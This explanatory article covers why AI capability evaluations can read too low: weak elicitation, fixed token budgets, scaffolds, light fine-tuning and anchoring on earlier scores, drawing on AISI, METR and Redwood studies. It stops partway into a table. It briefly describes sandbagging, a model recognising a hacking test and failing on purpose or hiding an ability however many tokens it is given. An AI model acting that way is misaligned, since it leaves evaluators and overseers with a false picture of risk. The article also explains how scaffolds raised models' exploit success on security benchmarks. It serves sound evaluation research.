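# How earlier scores and weak elicitation lead AI evaluators to underestimate capabilities

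## What does a capability test measure, and when does it read too low?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, not what it tends to do. Developers, government institutes and independent groups run these tests on language models in fields such as software engineering, mathematics, medicine and computer security. The results matter because leading developers have published safety policies that name thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks and need new safeguards. The policies also share an intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their full capabilities, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

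A capability test records what a model did under one set of conditions, and the same model often does more under better ones. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Underelicitation means testing a model under conditions that leave part of its ability unseen. Ability is also only one part of risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a demonstration that a system can complete a task is little evidence of when the system will attempt it.

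### One task, from instruction to score

Terminal-Bench is a widely used set of 89 tasks that a model must carry out on a computer's command line, such as compiling code or configuring a system. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has four parts: a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off computer environment with the necessary files), a set of automatic tests that check the outcome, and a reference solution that proves the task can be done. The instruction might be to repair a program that will not compile.

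A language model only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file on its own. The scaffold, which some sources call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it in the container and returns the output, which the model reads before writing its next command. The loop continues until the model submits its work or reaches a limit.

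Evaluators have to choose the limits of a test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave their models a command line and Python for 86 of these tasks, with a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes.) When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. The model could submit up to 999 times per attempt. After each submission, the scaffold reported whether the answer was correct in one version of the experiment, and only that it had been saved in the other. Each model made five attempts at every task in each version. An attempt scored one point if it passed the tests bundled with the task and zero otherwise.

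The benchmark score is an average over many such results, and nearly every detail in that description can change it, including how attempts are counted. A model that repairs the program in one attempt out of five scores 20% on that task if the evaluator averages the attempts and 100% if only the best one counts. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, and they present their scores as a lower bound on what simple, general techniques can bring out.

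### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

If a model writes a program that compiles and passes its tests, the model could do the task, at least under those conditions, provided the evaluator has ruled out a lucky guess, a faulty test and a memorised solution. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say the main positive use of testing is to establish a lower bound on a model's ability in this way. They add that the bound applies only to the tasks tested. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but its score may not carry over to real-world work, which differs from the questions in the set.

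A failure is much harder to interpret. METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines sort failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them. Some are spurious: a bug in the scaffold cuts off the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an unchecked answer with plenty of its budget left. Others seem to be real limits, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept and there is no obvious fix. METR also describes tradeoffs, such as a model that checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry might help on this task but cause it to fail another. METR based these categories on its experience and had not tested whether failures really fall into them, so it calls its recommendations informed guesses. Still, the examples show that a model can score zero either because its instructions were cut off or because it can't do the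 task.

Chance can also produce a score of zero. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis" because unstable output, ambiguous wording or a mistake in reading the answer could each explain the failure.

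So the step from "the model failed" to "the model cannot" needs more support than it usually gets. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. If the model had the ability, and the test conditions were good enough to bring it out, the model would have passed.
2. The model did not pass.
3. The test conditions were good enough to bring the ability out.
4. Therefore the model lacks the ability.

The short version leaves out line 3, the premise that elicitation was adequate. Without that premise, a failed test shows only that either the model lacks the ability or the test was inadequate. The same conclusion follows from the philosophical account in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), which proposes, roughly, that a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On this account, a failed test counts against the ability only if the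 model was "trying" during the test, and a run with half the instructions missing doesn't count as trying.

Barnett and Thiergart addressed this kind of hidden premise in an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify*. Developers increasingly defend a release with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a safety case should openly state and justify the assumptions behind its evaluations. They say safety cases often assume that a model which shows no dangerous ability in testing probably cannot do harm with that ability, and that milder warning signs will appear before a dangerous ability does. Both assumptions depend on the tests detecting the abilities the model has.

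A failed test is evidence that a model lacks an ability, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the test misses an ability the model has, and the score doesn't show this. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a model has some ability, and that a model without it always fails. If *m* is the chance that the test misses the ability when it is present, the probability that a model has the ability despite failing is *m*/(1 + *m*). That probability is 9% if the test misses one time in ten, 33% if it misses half the time, and close to the original 50% if it nearly always misses.

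Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can find that quantity. They know of no principled way to tell whether elicitation could be improved, and they conclude that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's ability. In their main example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a type of memory error) in a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A later team, Project Naptime, put the same model in a new scaffold. By Barnett and Thiergart's account, it then exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. This one case doesn't show how often tests underestimate ability by that much, but it does show that we can't safely assume elicitation was adequate.

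### The elicitation gap needs an amount of effort and an actor

The shortfall itself has a simple definition. The elicitation gap is the score reachable with a stated amount of further effort, *E*, minus the score measured:

gap(*E*) = score reachable with *E* − measured score

The gap is undefined until somebody states *E*, because an hour of prompt-writing and a year of retraining both count as further effort but lead to different scores. METR aims at what "moderate amounts of elicitation effort" might reach, including some further training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes more sharply between latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, and absent ones, which the model acquires only through explicit training. This distinction is useful but hard to apply in practice, because a small amount of training may remove a habit of refusing while a large amount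 teaches a new skill. With no limit on training, the formula would measure what the model could become.

Whether a test score is too low also depends on who is using the model, because some users can put more effort into drawing out its capabilities than others. In an invented example, an evaluator measures 30% on a set of hacking tasks. With the same model on the same day, an ordinary user typing into a chat window might reach 15%, so the test doesn't underestimate what that person can do. A well-funded criminal group with its own scaffold might reach 50%, which is 20 points above the evaluator's score. The developer, who can retrain the model and remove its refusals, might reach 65%.

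AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that malicious actors differ in their technical skill at applying elicitation methods, in whether they know the field well enough to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in their access to computing power. Computing budget is the easiest of these to vary in a test. McFadyen and colleagues treat performance at very large budgets as evidence about what well-resourced actors could do, and performance at small budgets as evidence about misuse by people with little money. To account for knowledge, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) suggests giving the model hints that stand for what the imagined attacker already knows, so that it does not fail at a step where a real attacker would not have needed its help. The same paper recommends that evaluators decide how to match elicitation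 effort to the attacker before testing starts. The EU's code of practice similarly requires its signatories to minimise under-elicitation and to match their elicitation to both the likely misusers and the expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

Specifying the actor also narrows a disagreement about whether evaluations can establish upper bounds on capability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as something that produces such a bound, while Barnett and Thiergart say evaluations cannot do this. But Redwood's bound is relative to particular people and a fixed setting. A test team stands in for the attackers, and the bound holds if the team is more capable than they are. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who outnumber the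 likely pool of lone terrorists and are probably more skilled. Barnett and Thiergart accept that such a comparison could work in principle for human misuse. In practice, they object, evaluators may not match a hostile state, whose abilities are secret, and if the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leak, attackers can retrain it just as the evaluators did. The comparison seems sound for amateurs but unreliable for states, and it offers little protection against a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had found.

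### Low readings with other causes

A test can also read too low even when the elicitation is faultless. If a benchmark has 100 questions and last year's model answered 97 correctly, a much more capable successor can gain only three points. Giving the successor more tokens won't help, because the test has no harder questions to measure its extra ability. For this reason, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has called for more demanding evaluations that resist saturation as models improve and can confirm a serious risk as well as rule one out.

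A score can also be too low because the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. For example, a model might detect that evaluators are testing its hacking skills and fail on purpose. An ordinary refusal is different because it is visible in the transcript and a little more training will usually remove it. Better tools and larger token budgets are the natural response to weak elicitation, but they don't fix a test that is too short, and a model that is hiding an ability may keep hiding it however many tokens it has.

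### Why a released system can outdo its own test

After a model is released, users connect it to tools that the evaluators did not have, leave it running for longer and try again when it fails. Repetition alone can make a large difference. If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of independent attempts, five attempts in a laboratory have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, so the evaluators will most likely record a failure. With two hundred attempts, spread over many users, the chance rises to about 98%. Repeated attempts help only if somebody can recognise a success, which is easy for a break-in that either works or does not, but much harder for a chemical recipe, where judging the answer takes expertise.

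A test result can also become too low as methods improve. Redwood Research notes that no developer's test team can match the entire machine-learning research community, which may find much better scaffolds and training methods after a model is released. It proposes forecasting such improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. Repeating the tests leaves time to respond only while the developer keeps the model secure on its own servers. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that differences between testing and deployment can also lead tests to overstate practical performance, and that gaps in testing create uncertainty without proving that a dangerous ability exists.

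### How an earlier score could keep a reading low

Anchoring means giving an earlier number more weight than its evidence warrants. The earlier number, called the anchor, pulls the later judgement towards itself.

Suppose a team's previous model scored 30% in a scaffold that cut off long instructions, and its next model scores 34% in the same scaffold. That looks like ordinary progress, so nobody reads the transcripts, and 34% becomes the baseline for the model after that. If the score had been 3%, someone would have looked for a bug. People stop looking for faults when a score matches their expectations, and here those expectations came from a faulty test.

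Sensible checks can still miss a score that is too low. METR advises evaluators to try out their whole procedure on a reference model such as GPT-4 and check that the score fits "reasonable expectations". This will catch a badly broken set-up, but not one with the same faults as the runs the expectations came from. METR also recommends that researchers read every test run in which the model fell short of the best score and write down why. This is better protection because it applies even when the total looks right.

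A score can also stay too low without any error of judgement. A team may keep last year's token budget so that its scores stay comparable, and that budget will limit the new model's score even if nobody on the team believes the old one. Researchers have measured the effect of budgets directly. The claim that old scores influence the people who run AI evaluations remains an inference from how people handle numbers in other settings, and no experiment on evaluation teams appears to have been published.

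## How much does the computing budget change the score?

A larger token budget can add more than ten percentage points to a model's score on one benchmark and almost nothing on another. The most detailed measurements come from the June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues. The study's Terminal-Bench runs were part of a larger experiment.

### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

In the main experiment, the researchers tested six models on five benchmarks. Three were successive releases from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three were from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Alongside Terminal-Bench, the researchers used SWE-Bench Pro, which tests work on real software projects; FrontierMath, which contains expert-level mathematics problems; Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert questions from many fields; and the hard part of HealthBench,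 where a second model grades medical answers against checklists written by doctors.

They also reused AISI's earlier data from two cybersecurity tests. The first is a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to find hidden text. The second, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. These data bring the total to 12 models, although only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took all seven tests.

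The other main benchmarks followed the same procedure as Terminal-Bench, including five attempts per task with feedback and five without. The budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, while the cybersecurity tests allowed 50 million and 100 million. A second model ended an attempt early if it judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent. The cybersecurity data include only attempts with feedback.

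### From a single score to a curve

A conventional test gives one number at one budget. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it reached its final score, so they could work out the result for every smaller budget as well. Their curve is

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is the score of attempt i, and κᵢ is the number of tokens attempt i had used when it first reached that score. The last term is 1 if κᵢ ≤ t and 0 otherwise, so S(t) is the mean score that the attempts had reached by t tokens.

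Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. Three succeed, after 0.8 million, 3 million and 9 million tokens, and two fail. The curve is at 20% from 0.8 million tokens, 40% from 3 million and 60% from 9 million. An evaluator who stops every attempt at 1 million tokens reports 20%, even though two more attempts would have succeeded with more tokens. The curve never falls, because an attempt keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks.

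Reading the scores for every budget off one long run saves a lot of computing, but it may exaggerate the value of a larger budget. METR (2026) points out that this shortcut gives the same results as separate runs only if an agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it expects to have. A model that knew it had only 1 million tokens might hurry, and so succeed more often by that point than a model expecting 10 million. METR considers the size of this effect unclear.

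To judge whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope at the cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

where y is the score in percent. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is about 0.30 of a tenfold increase, so dividing by log₁₀(2) converts the gain into points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 43% at the cap of 10 million, the slope is 3/0.30, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. The test ended while the score was still rising, so 43% is a lower bound. That doesn't mean the model would reach 53% at 100 million tokens, because the slope may shrink along the way.

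The researchers counted a curve as having reached a plateau when this slope fell below 1, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget. All six models were still improving at the cap on Terminal-Bench, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks and three of the five on The Last Ones. All six had levelled off on HealthBench, and results on the other three benchmarks were mixed. On FrontierMath, each model made only 60 attempts under each feedback condition, so a single success in the second half of the budget was enough to keep the slope above the threshold.

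### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The gain from a larger budget depends on the starting budget, which published results often omit. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 sources reporting results on their benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token limit. For Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, where evaluators usually limit time or turns, the researchers estimated the equivalent in tokens from their own runs. Where the usual budgets covered a range, they measured the gain from the highest budget in that range.

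| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Mean gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase in budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
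| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The final column shows each mean gain divided by the logarithm of the increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare. The comparison is rough because the published limits for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench count only the text a model writes, while the study's budgets also count the text it reads.

The two large gains have spreads almost as large as the gains, so the models must have differed widely in how much they benefited. The FrontierMath sample also has only 12 tasks, each worth 8.3 points, and the average gain amounts to less than one and a half extra tasks. The researchers used the public FrontierMath problems and warn that some of them may have been in newer models' training data.

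Terminal-Bench's mean gain is small, but its budget rose by less than 40%. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget is about 9 points, more than on Humanity's Last Exam. This fits the finding that all six models were still improving when the test ended. On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, the score barely changed even though the budget nearly doubled.

A few weeks later, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post on this line of research, reported a much larger gain on software tasks. Performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro increased by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The two results are compatible because they measure gains from different starting budgets. The usual limits correspond to about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and about 0.5 million to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The earlier study measured gains from the top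 of each range, after most of the improvement had already happened, while the blog post started near the bottom.

The post doesn't specify whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase, but its figure for Humanity's Last Exam suggests a relative one. The post reports a gain of about 22% on that test for budgets of up to 5 million tokens, while the study found a gain of only 11.9 points over a much wider range, from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. A score that never falls as the budget grows can't rise more over part of a range than over all of it, so the 22% can hardly be percentage points unless the post describes only the models that gained most. If the 25% on Terminal-Bench is also a relative increase, the score would have risen from about 53% at 1 million tokens to the 66% that the study's models averaged at 10 million.

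An evaluator who set the limit at the low end of normal practice would therefore have underestimated the Terminal-Bench score by about 13 points, compared with about 1 point at the high end. Evaluators were using both limits, and a reader who saw only the final score couldn't have known which one applied.

### Why a fixed budget can understate newer models more

A newer model can beat an older one by solving tasks the older one could not, by using fewer tokens on the same tasks, or by succeeding more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves at least twice, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Efficiency is the number of tokens it writes before solving a task within its reach. Reliability is the share of its attempts at those tasks that succeed.

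Reach grew on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Between the oldest and newest models, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within a model's reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag tasks, 25 on Terminal-Bench and less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

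Efficiency improved less evenly. The newest models needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest on the capture-the-flag tasks and about two-thirds as many on Terminal-Bench, but the researchers found no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. These averages could understate the improvement, since newer models also solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model had solved, they found the same pattern on the benchmarks with enough such tasks.

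A small computing budget can hide much of a newer model's progress, because newly solvable tasks tend to be hard and hard tasks often take many tokens. A small budget would be enough if newer models had only become more efficient, since they would finish the same work sooner. In an invented example, an older model scores 30% at 1 million tokens and 33% at 10 million, while its successor scores 36% and 60%. The successor leads by 6 points at the small budget and 27 points at the large one, so an evaluator who used only the small budget would miss most of the difference.

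The real data show this pattern only on some benchmarks. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models almost always gained more from each additional token. The rank correlation between release date and the steepness of the curve was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.60 on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, which could be chance with only six models, and between −0.07 and 0.20 on the other three benchmarks. The claim that fixed budgets increasingly understate ability is therefore well supported in cybersecurity but uncertain elsewhere.

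*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project by AISI and the security company Irregular, had already reported the cybersecurity result in March 2026. Older models gained less from very large budgets, while models from November 2025 onwards could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but the total grows quickly with many tasks and repeated attempts. AISI's estimates of the length of cyber tasks that models can complete also rise with the budget.

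Tight budgets can also distort comparisons between models of the same age. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) imposed limits of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens on six models that normally reason without a fixed limit. Without these limits, the models' average use ranged from about 4,800 tokens (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) to 18,100 (Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus). Accuracy fell substantially under tight limits, but models that reasoned more concisely generally lost less, so a score under a severe limit partly reflects how concisely a model reasons.

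More tokens can also partly make up for less training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training computation takes about 25 times more computation when the model is used. An old model with a large budget might match a new model with a small one, and comparing them would show little progress. To track progress, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a large shared range.

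### Longer tasks need more tokens

Small budgets hide agents' ability to do hard tasks partly because longer tasks take more work. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to complete a task with the time a skilled human would take, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks. Tasks that take humans longer needed more tokens even in these most efficient runs, which suggests that the token use reflects the work itself and not only inefficiency.

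AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If human time is the input and tokens are the output, that means

tokens needed = c × (human time)ᵏ

where c is a constant and k is the exponent. With k = 1, a task that takes ten times as long needs ten times the tokens; with k = 0.7, it needs about five times as many.

Token use rises much faster than this in AISI's own examples, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. Even with k = 1, the hour-long task should take only 60 times as many tokens as the one-minute task, but in these examples it takes about a thousand times as many. The figures fit better if the exponent describes human time as a function of tokens. *Think Fast* (2026) reports a relationship of that kind across models' time horizons, which express the difficulty of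 the questions a model can handle. It measured this difficulty in both human solving time and reasoning tokens, and found that ten times the human time went with roughly 15 times the tokens.

The exact exponent is also uncertain, more so than the general direction, because AISI could plot only tasks that some agent had solved. Tasks that needed more tokens than the evaluators allowed are missing, which could make the relationship look flatter among long tasks. AISI cautions that the data vary widely around the trend and cover only software and cybersecurity. It has announced a fuller paper.

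A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, one such task, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could complete the task with more tokens.

Token use can therefore rise for two reasons, which Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates. Up to some task length, an AI system's costs grow roughly in line with a human's, so it spends more because the task is bigger. Beyond that length, each further improvement takes more and more computation. Evaluators who stop a model in the first range record it as unable to do a task when it only needed a budget that fit the task's size. In the second range, a larger budget still raises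 the score, but the extra ability may be too expensive for most people to use.

### One long attempt or several short ones

Evaluators also choose how a model may use its computing budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model submit more than once within an attempt helped on all five main benchmarks. From the first submission to the last, the share of attempts with a correct answer rose least on FrontierMath (6 percentage points) and most on Humanity's Last Exam (17 points).

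On Humanity's Last Exam, much of that gain depended on feedback. Repeated submission added 25 points when the scaffold reported whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it did not. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions so that a model couldn't just try every option. Even so, such feedback is rare outside a test, because someone with an unsolved expert question usually has nobody to mark the answers. Feedback is more realistic in software and hacking, where success is easy to check.

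How attempts ended helps explain why some curves flattened. With feedback, about 99% of the unsuccessful attempts at SWE-Bench Pro stopped because the model kept giving equivalent answers, and 1% ran out of tokens. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the unsuccessful attempts ran out of tokens. A larger budget can help an attempt that was still making progress, but it does little when the model keeps repeating equivalent answers.

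A fresh start might help such a model, so the researchers also calculated the effect of dividing the same total budget among ten independent attempts and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. At the full budget, this raised the average result by 28 points on HealthBench, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, 6 on Terminal-Bench and 3 on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. It helped only when each short attempt had enough tokens to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts began to do better than one at a total of about 219,000 tokens, but on SWE-Bench Pro that took at least 23 million. Newer models tended to benefit less, and the three newest models on FrontierMath did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

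The HealthBench figure is uncertain because the model that graded the answers made large errors in both directions, judging by the researchers' comparison of its marks with those of two stronger models. They argue that such errors cancel out over many submissions. That is true of an average, but picking the best of ten results tends to select those that were marked too high, so part of the 28 points may come from grading errors. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable because the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in the same kind of check.

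*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared long runs with independent attempts over a much wider range, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using four agent systems on four benchmarks. It measured solution quality with Elo ratings, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Independent attempts are a natural baseline because their gain can be calculated. Among eleven attempts of the same kind, the best is ten times as likely to be one of the first ten as to be the eleventh. The best of ten attempts therefore has ten-to-one odds of beating a single attempt, so using ten times the tokens raises the rating by exactly 400 points.

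At small budgets, several systems improved faster by building on earlier work than they would have by starting again. Their gains slowed at larger budgets, but solutions kept improving up to 100 million tokens. If the slowing continues, one long run will have no lasting advantage over repeated fresh starts. An evaluator who sees a long run slowing down may therefore find more ability by starting new runs.

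### When more tokens don't help

HealthBench is the clearest case where longer runs hardly change the score. Every model's score plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. A model giving medical advice without tools can't check that advice by examining the patient or running a test.

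*Beyond Success Rate*, a July 2026 paper on security agents, found a similar contrast within cybersecurity. Success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, rose with the money and tokens available. On BOTS v1, which tests defensive investigation, spending more did not reliably improve results, and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the highest score at a lower cost than some of its competitors. The paper stresses that a defender has to find the right records and validate the answer, which extra tokens alone don't guarantee.

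Some agents also stop long before using up their budget. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn their abilities into cheap, reusable tools, with a limit of 5 million tokens per run. Some agents improved substantially when the experimenters removed the limit, but in 39 of the 60 original runs the agent had declared the task complete. A larger budget would not have helped one agent, which concluded that it had 49 items to process when there were millions, delivered 49 answers, and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

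When a curve flattens early, METR considers a score at one reasonable budget sufficient for most purposes. But it is hard to know why a curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues used a single scaffold and did not try methods such as having the model explore several branches and check each one. They say the flat HealthBench curve could reflect missing medical knowledge, a grader that can't recognise better answers, or a scaffold that doesn't suit the task. A larger token budget would fix none of these, but a different scaffold might fix the last.

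## How much do tools, software and further training change the score?

Even with a fixed token budget, an evaluator can raise a model's score by changing the prompt or the software around the model, or by training the model a little more.

Better tools and scaffolds let a model find out what it would otherwise have to guess. A model writing an attack on a program without running it has to infer how the program arranges its memory. With a debugger, the model can run the program, inspect the memory and correct its input. Better prompts change how the model approaches the task, for instance through an instruction to reason before acting.

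Giving a model several attempts at a problem raises its score if a checker can identify a correct answer among them. If a model solves a problem in 30% of independent attempts, a perfect checker choosing among ten attempts would raise the score to 97%, while picking one at random would leave it at 30%. Unlike selection, light further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model's weights, but it takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original training. It often teaches habits, such as following instructions or calling a tool in the right format.

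### Expressing gains as training computation

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test and a ten-point gain on a trivia quiz may represent very different improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains on one scale by asking how much extra training computation would have had the same effect. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain (CEG):

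CEG = C′ / C

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to match the enhanced model's score. If a model scores 40% alone and 55% with a calculator, and an unaided model would need five times the training computation to score 55%, the calculator's CEG is 5.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the CEG for Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. Toolformer outscored GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. By their estimate, GPT-3 took 20 times as much computation to train, so the CEG on these tests is more than 20. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. On question-answering tests,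 the largest model that Toolformer beat took about seven times as much computation to train, so they could conclude only that the CEG was more than 7.

Most of the techniques they reviewed had a CEG above 5. The table gives six of them.

| Technique | What changes | CEG | Extra training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Fine-tuning to use five tools | Over 20 on three kinds of test | 0.1% | Unchanged |
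| Few-shot prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | A prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS agent | A scaffold that explores several solutions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Verification | A trained checker picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
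| InstructGPT | Fine-tuning on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

The InstructGPT figure shows why a large CEG doesn't necessarily mean a large new ability. A raw language model continues whatever text it receives, and more training of the same kind does little to make it follow instructions. The CEG is enormous because it would take so much extra computation to match the effect of a few examples.

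Davidson and colleagues took all their results from other papers, have little confidence in any single estimate, and did not work out how much several techniques would add when combined. Developers have also since built some of these techniques into the models. The paper that introduced the benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how step-by-step reasoning began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model. An evaluator who adds "think step by step" to the prompt of a current reasoning model shouldn't expect the gain that researchers saw in 2022.

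### What OpenAI's training added to GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an experiment that separated the effects of a developer's training from those of an outside team's later efforts. METR ran three versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold, which offered a command line and Python. One was the raw model before any training to follow instructions, and the others were OpenAI's releases of March and June 2023. The test had 195 tasks, including building a small web server, repairing faulty servers and answering research questions. METR had not used these tasks to develop its own agents. It allowed 500,000 tokens per task, by which point the scores had levelled off.

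The raw model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the June release on 30%, a gain that METR gives as 26 percentage points before rounding. METR then kept the June model and improved everything else it could, adding tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images, and reworking the prompts. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a copy fine-tuned by METR on 8,947 human ratings chose among them. The score rose to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

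This result is evidence against the idea that every released model has a lot of untapped ability. METR specialised in building agents, used about a year of scaffold development and trained its own system for choosing actions, but its work added less than a third of what OpenAI's training had added. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. The same data also show that an evaluator could badly underestimate a model by testing it before that training.

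The gap could be larger than the experiment found. Each score had a margin of error of 6 points, so if the errors were independent, the true gain from METR's work could have been anywhere from about zero to 16 points. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed one type of training, and the tasks didn't focus on dangerous abilities, where OpenAI may have left more room for improvement. But METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 26 points may overstate what OpenAI's training added.

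METR also tried two publicly available agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model, so using outside software can lower a score as well as raise it.

### Two cybersecurity scores that later teams raised

Gains were much larger on tests first run under very restrictive conditions. In Meta's CyberSecEval 2 (2024), a model received the source code of a small program and had to reply with an input that would exploit or crash it. The model had to give its answer in a fixed format, without any reasoning, and couldn't run the program. Meta's researchers concluded that then-current language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

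Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the format made the tasks unrealistically difficult. Their scaffold, Project Naptime, gave the model room to reason, a code browser, Python, a debugger and an automatic check of its answer, with up to 16 steps per attempt. Barnett and Thiergart cite this case, in which the best score on the buffer overflow tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00. Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's original prompt up to 20 times per task, so the effect of the scaffold can be separated from that of repetition. The scores below are averages, and 1.00 means full marks on every task.

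| Model | Original prompt, one attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
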